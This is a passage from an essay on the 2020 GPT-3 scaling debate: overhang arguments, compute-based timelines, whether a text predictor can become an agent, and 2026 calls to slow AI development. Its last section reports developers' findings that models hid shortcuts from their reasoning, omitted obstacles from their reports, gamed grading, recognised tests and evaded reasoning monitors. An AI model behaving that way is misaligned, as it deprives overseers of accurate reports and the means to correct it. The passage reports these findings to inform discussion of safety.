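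The other sceptics' predictions are harder to judge. Shannon Vallor expected the next version of GPT-3 to reverse its position every few sentences, as GPT-3 had. A model that can sustain one argument through millions of checked lines has overcome that failing in mathematics, but Vallor was writing about a shared human world. Bender and Koller's claim about meaning still stands because they never specified which tasks a model would fail. Yann LeCun compared scaling up language models to building higher-flying aeroplanes to reach the moon. Models have certainly broken records since then, but LeCun didn't specify what a model would have to do to count as reaching the moon.

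Alexander, who bet a reader in 2022 that larger models would fix earlier models' errors, was closer to right about particular mistakes, but Marcus and Davis were right that a person who relies on a model's answer needs it to be right every time. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports a test in which 14 per cent of seven chatbots' answers about how to vote in that November's American elections were wrong or out of date. That is a much lower rate than GPT-3's in 2020 on questions that Marcus and Davis had picked for their difficulty, but it is still too high for someone relying on the answers to vote.

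Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. The way companies now train models would produce such a gap. Software can check a proof or test a program automatically, so a model can practise on millions of examples and learn from every result. A eulogy or a business plan is much harder to score. Epoch AI saw the beginnings of this gap in 2025, when reasoning models were far ahead in competition mathematics but hardly better at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken.

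The gap has narrowed. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al.) introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice that of GPT-6 Astra. The model still fell short on most of the projects, in the same month that the Riemann hypothesis was proved. Each project also comes with a clear brief and a finished human version for comparison, which makes it easier to judge than much of people's work.

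## What the reading implied for AI risk

Many people followed the argument over GPT-3 because of what it implied for safety. If AI improves only when somebody has a new idea, each idea is at least an event that others can notice. If it improves whenever somebody pays for more hardware, a dangerous system could appear as soon as a company decides to build one. There would be no scientific breakthrough to give warning, and nobody might yet know how to make the system safe. Step by step, the worry is this:

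1. Language models get better as they grow, without a new design.
2. Companies can already afford models hundreds of times larger than GPT-3.
3. Such models need few further ideas, or none, to match people at most kinds of work.
4. They could therefore arrive within years.
5. A system that capable might pursue goals its makers did not intend.
6. Nobody knows how to prevent this.

Alexander gives the first step in the opening of his post, as the Astral Codex Ten Podcast reproduces it, and does not mention danger there. Gwern made the case for the second step and much of the third, and writers on LessWrong developed the argument further that summer. The last two steps are older than GPT-3. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had argued years earlier that a system optimising for a goal will often push whatever the goal leaves out to an extreme. For example, a machine told only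 to cut a factory's costs could pollute the river.

GPT-3 made the old argument about AI risk more urgent and raised doubts about safety research. One LessWrong commenter complained that much of this research seemed designed for a hypothetical kind of AI and would not help with the kind companies were building.

### The overhang

Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London, gave Gwern's idea of a hardware overhang a more alarming meaning in *Are We in an AI Overhang?*, published on LessWrong in late July 2020. Jones defined an overhang as a situation in which people have long been able to build transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) but have not, because nobody has realised it is possible. When somebody finally builds it, it is much more capable than anyone expected.

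Jones put the cost of GPT-3 at $5 million for computing and perhaps $10 million for staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment. Jones thought a company with that kind of budget could plausibly spend $1 billion or more on a model a hundred times larger. Google's sister company Waymo was already raising $2 billion at a time for driverless cars, which were further from the market.

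The estimate of $5 million implied a price of about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day. Jones calculated that consumer graphics cards, running at their full theoretical speed for a year, would cut this to $25. At that price, GPT-3 would have cost about $91,000, and a model with a hundred times the compute about $9 million. Jones strongly suspected that nobody could reach that efficiency, since otherwise GPT-3 would have appeared much earlier.

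Money was not the only possible limit, and Jones went through several others:

| Possible limit | Jones's estimate |
|---|---|
| Text | A model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would want 10 trillion tokens, and the world's 130 million books hold more words than that |
| Chips | GPT-3 used about 1 per cent of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales, so several projects a hundred times larger could exhaust the supply |
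| Networking | Linking 500,000 processors instead of 500 might be a serious problem |
| Cost of use | GPT-3 wrote about 500 pages per dollar, and a model 1,000 times larger would cost about $2 a page |
| Competition | Nothing like a patent protects a trained model, so rivals could drive profits towards zero |

Jones thought none of these was decisive and expected GPT-3 to trigger projects a hundred times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook, on "timelines measured in months". That did not happen, and nine months later Jones called the post "shrill" and wrote that reality had fallen well short of its fears. GPT-4, which used about 70 times GPT-3's compute, came out in March 2023, more than two and a half years after the post.

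Jones had been roughly right about what companies could afford, but they spent it later than Jones expected because the people who controlled the budgets were much harder to persuade. Gwern had already written that the limiting factor was "less hardware than human". Such a delay does not make an overhang safer, because if nobody spends the money for ten years while chips get cheaper, the first company to change its mind can make a bigger jump.

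Some people who feared advanced AI saw a benefit in OpenAI's spending. The LessWrong writer orthonormal thought it at least made a hardware overhang less likely, and others argued that using as much compute as possible now would leave fewer surprises for later. Their critics replied that this works only if progress slows before the systems become dangerous, and that otherwise the spending just brings the danger forward.

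Gwern described another overhang, which arises because a network costs far more to train than to run. The hardware used to train a model can run thousands of copies of it. At Jones's rate of 500 pages per dollar, the $5 million spent training GPT-3 would buy 2.5 billion pages of its writing. A company that trained a machine as capable as a good engineer would therefore have a very large number of them almost at once.

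### How many ideas were missing?

In *Developmental Stages of GPTs*, also from July 2020, orthonormal argued for the third step. For years orthonormal had told people that transformative AI might be one or two conceptual breakthroughs away. Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-2 suggested that transformative AI might need no more breakthroughs, and that something like GPT-6 or GPT-7 might be enough.

The argument compares a series of growing networks to a child passing through developmental stages. Each GPT could do things its predecessor could not, although nobody had added components for those new abilities. If a transformative system's abilities take a moderate number of such stages to develop, more scale will eventually produce all of them. orthonormal was very unsure how many stages remained, but found it plausible that they would take only a few years. nostalgebraist would have objected to the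 comparison, since he did not think GPT-3 had reached a new stage.

Another LessWrong writer listed GPT-3's limitations. Its objective was to produce a realistic continuation, whether or not the content was correct. It could not spend more computation on a harder question, had no memory beyond its prompt, and could not use a calculator or keep notes in a file. Making the model larger does not fix most of these limitations. A bigger GPT-3 does more computation per token, but still does the same amount for easy and hard tokens.

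Later systems have most of the missing abilities, partly because of reasoning training and tools. So orthonormal was wrong that no further ideas were needed, but right that only a few might be needed. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model a little over four years after the post, and the basic network was still a transformer.

### Turning compute into dates

In a footnote, Gwern estimated when a model might predict text as well as a human reader. He guessed that GPT-3's loss was about twice a human's and used OpenAI's formula to calculate that halving it would take 2.2 million times as much compute as GPT-3 had used. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, a run would reach that amount in 2027. He also considered a slower scenario, in which the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every 16 months. A training run that would have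 cost about $10 trillion in 2020 would then cost about $1 billion in 2038.

He noted that most people expected the fast doubling to end soon, and that a result like his was a good reason to agree. Both dates have a worse problem, since no amount of compute could halve GPT-3's loss if the loss has a floor where DeepMind later estimated. The dates are really estimates of how fast budgets and hardware might grow.

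Ajeya Cotra, who worked for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, started from the human brain instead. Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, asked when somebody would be able to afford to train transformative AI. Alexander explains the method in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*:

1. Estimate how much computation a human brain does.
2. Estimate how much compute it would take, with current methods, to train a network that does as much.
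3. Reduce that amount over time to allow for better algorithms.
4. Find the year in which cheaper hardware and larger budgets make the rest affordable.

The second step is by far the most uncertain. A brain that does 10^15 operations a second, Cotra's central estimate, does about 10^24 in thirty years. That is about three times what was used to train GPT-3, which was nothing like an adult human. At the other extreme, repeating all the computation done by animals' nervous systems during evolution would take about 10^41 operations. Cotra used six comparisons, or "anchors", including some based on how training requirements grow with the size of a network. As Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains, Cotra divided 90 per cent of the probability among them and reserved 10 per cent for the possibility that they are all too low.

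*Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) reports that Cotra's earlier draft gave transformative AI a chance of roughly 15 per cent by 2036 and a median date of about 2050. When the draft appeared in September 2020, Cotra warned that its numbers were "very much in flux". Most of the work on it predates GPT-3, so it is partly independent support for the idea that compute sets the pace, but it is weak support for the idea that danger was close. Jones, Gwern and Cotra all treated compute as central, and their estimates ranged from months for the next giant models to the middle of the century for transformative AI.

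Forecasts have since moved towards the earlier dates. By 2022, Cotra's own median was 2040. In February 2026, Alexander revisited the subject in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and found that most of the draft's disputed assumptions had held up. But he wrote that a forecast centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", and that most current estimates fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

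Better algorithms could account for much of the difference. Cotra assumed that they would halve the compute needed for a given result every two or three years. Epoch AI later estimated that it halved every eight months. Over six years, halving every two and a half years reduces the compute needed about fivefold, while halving every eight months reduces it 512-fold. At Cotra's rate, reaching a 512-fold reduction would take another 16 years or so.

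Not everyone agrees that the old median has proved wrong. Cotra defined transformative AI strictly, as AI that could raise world economic growth from 2 or 3 per cent a year to 20 or 30 per cent. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that an AI could match people at many tasks without causing such growth, and still gave a median of about 2045. The forecasts that changed most are about what AI can do, and there is much less evidence about how fast an economy would change in response.

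### What reassurance is worth

Many AI experts in 2020 were not alarmed. Gwern thought their comments on risk were meaningless because they "would make the same public statements" whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true. The logic is sound, because a reassuring statement is evidence of safety only if people are more likely to make it when they are safe.

To show that experts do behave this way, Gwern cited a 1940 *Scientific American* article, "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen", which advised readers to stop losing sleep over the atomic bomb when the British bomb project had already begun. He also pointed to researchers who had argued in the mid-2010s that deep learning would soon disappoint, few of whom had publicly admitted their mistake. He thought they all spoke with the same calm authority but made no numerical predictions and could not say what would change their minds.

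A few bad cases do not prove that experts' opinions never respond to the facts. Some researchers had specific doubts that GPT-3 could have refuted but did not. It did poorly on reading comprehension, for example. Even if the charge is entirely correct, it only removes a reason for comfort, without giving a reason for alarm. LessWrong's members had feared advanced AI long before GPT-2 existed, so a sceptic could make the same charge against them and say that they would have found GPT-3 frightening whatever its scores.

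### Can a text predictor be dangerous?

GPT-3 continues a piece of text and then stops. One LessWrong commenter thought it looked more like a service than a step toward general intelligence, since it would do what people asked but would not come up with tasks itself. On this view, a larger GPT would be a better service, and somebody could use it to do harm, but it would have no aims of its own.

Another commenter replied that a language model could easily become part of a larger system. For example, a researcher could fine-tune GPT-3 on the player-written guide to the computer game NetHack and connect it to a program that learns to play by trial and error. That program would supply the goal and draw on the language model's knowledge.

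Gwern went further in an appendix he wrote for his essay in 2022 or later. He argued that the text GPT-3 learned from is full of people, real and fictional, who make plans to get what they want. To predict what they will write or do next, a model has to imitate their planning, and a user can then prompt it to play such a character. "A sufficiently accurate simulation of an agent just is an agent," he wrote. His example was SayCan, a system in which a language model chose the steps for a real robot. When somebody asked for a can of Coke, the model planned the steps to find one and bring it back.

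He doubted that removing people from the training data would solve the problem. Even a lifeless system is often easier to predict when treated as if it wanted something. For example, someone looking at a map might guess that a river will "choose" the steepest way down. A network that has to predict many different systems might learn the same shortcut and end up with a general way of representing goals. Gwern admitted that nobody could say how much data, or what kind, would cause this.

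The pseudonymous writer janus found it unnatural to describe GPT as an agent that only cares about playing roles, and compared this to describing physics as an agent that only cares about following the laws of physics. The disagreement matters in practice because, if the goals belong to the character, they last only as long as the text does, and a different prompt produces different goals. Such a character could still do plenty of damage if the model controls a robot or a bank account, but that is a different danger from a network that keeps one aim in every conversation.

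In 2019, safety researchers had suggested that training might produce a network that searches for ways to achieve a goal, and that this goal might differ from the one its makers had trained it on. The theory assumes that ordinary training can give a network general abilities that nobody built in. Rohin Shah, who created the Alignment Newsletter and now works at Google DeepMind, thought GPT-3 was evidence that networks can learn to "reason generally", but not that they learn to "perform search" for an objective of their own.

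GPT-3's addition results suggest that it had learned a procedure for adding numbers, but such a procedure has no goals. The evidence from 2020 therefore made one assumption behind the fear of AI more credible, that larger models would keep improving, but it did not test the fear itself.

Much of this dispute has become less urgent because companies now deliberately train language models to act as agents. A LessWrong critic of Gwern's views on agency had thought the real risk was competitive pressure to use tools as agents, and events have confirmed this. It is still unclear whether text prediction alone would produce lasting goals, because the agents of 2026 have had a great deal of other training.

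### Benchmarks, warnings and publicity

Even someone who accepted every forecast about test scores could object that a high score does not make a model dangerous. GPT-3 got 65.2 per cent on analogy questions from an American college entrance exam, where the average applicant got 57. The next-largest model in the series had scored more than ten points lower, so one increase in size took the score from below the average applicant's to above it. One reader saw this as support for an old argument that AI would pass through the human range quickly. But computers passed the human range at chess in the 1990s without threatening anyone, and another commenter pointed out that a surprising success is also a reason to think the task was easier than it seemed.

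A second objection is that steady progress gives people more warning than a sudden breakthrough would. Alexander explained the idea in a passage preserved in the wiki entry *GPT-2*. If AI improves gradually, it will become obvious that something enormous is happening before the situation is desperate. Researchers will have time to test systems slightly below human level, and governments time to act.

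The usual reply is that the steady trend is in loss, not in abilities. One LessWrong writer noted that "code a simple video game" and "break out of confinement and kill everyone" are both abilities, and that neither can be predicted from a forecast of the average loss. This reply is strong if a single training run can bring a large, unexpected gain. So far, though, events have favoured the objection, since six years passed between GPT-3 and the models of late 2026, and hundreds of millions of people used the systems that came in between.

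Another worry was that the argument might do harm. When Gwern explained on LessWrong that Google and DeepMind had the money to overtake OpenAI but lacked the conviction, a reader asked whether the comment should get much attention, since it was in effect a persuasive essay on why other groups should compete. Gwern's essay quotes Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who thought the only atomic secret worth keeping was that a bomb was possible. Wiener wrote that scientists are already halfway to solving a problem once they know it has a solution.

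Others answered that technology executives could work this out for themselves, and that OpenAI's public service drew more attention to the possibility than any forum comment did. The large companies' slow response suggests that essays had little effect on them. However, essays can also influence researchers who later join or found such companies, and that effect is much harder to trace.

### Misbehaviour and the calls to slow down

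In 2020 the claim that a capable model might act against its makers' wishes was mostly theoretical, but developers now publish evidence about it. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that its newest models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces than GPT-6 Astra had, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. According to the accompanying safety report, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

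*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. This taught the model not to mention its shortcuts. It discussed them openly 61 per cent less often, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google also reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

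Most of this looks like what one would expect from a system that learns from rewards and finds easier ways to get them, which is close to Russell's point about whatever a goal leaves out. None of it shows a model with a secret, lasting goal. But when a model can tell it is being tested, every reassuring result is less informative, much as Gwern had said of reassuring experts.

Methods of preventing misbehaviour have improved but are still not dependable. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Yet in December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such training "often generalizes poorly". The claim that nobody knows how to make these systems safe is now too strong for everyday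 behaviour, though it is still roughly true for systems much more capable than today's.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Jones had described the danger behind this request in 2020, as the most extreme path from a much larger GPT, in which a model becomes good enough to design better algorithms and hardware and progress no longer has to wait for people.

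In September, Dario Amodei, who had led the GPT-3 project at OpenAI before becoming Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described a proposed law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training runs. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

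Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had supported the September call, while David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. The suspicion is reasonable, because a leading company gains from rules that hold back its rivals, and a warning about a product's power also advertises it. By Gwern's test, the warnings count as evidence only if these people would be less likely to give them without the danger. Asking that the government be able to stop one's own training runs is stronger evidence than expressing general concern, because it could do the company great harm. The employees' letter is stronger still, because many signers would lose money if their companies grew more slowly.
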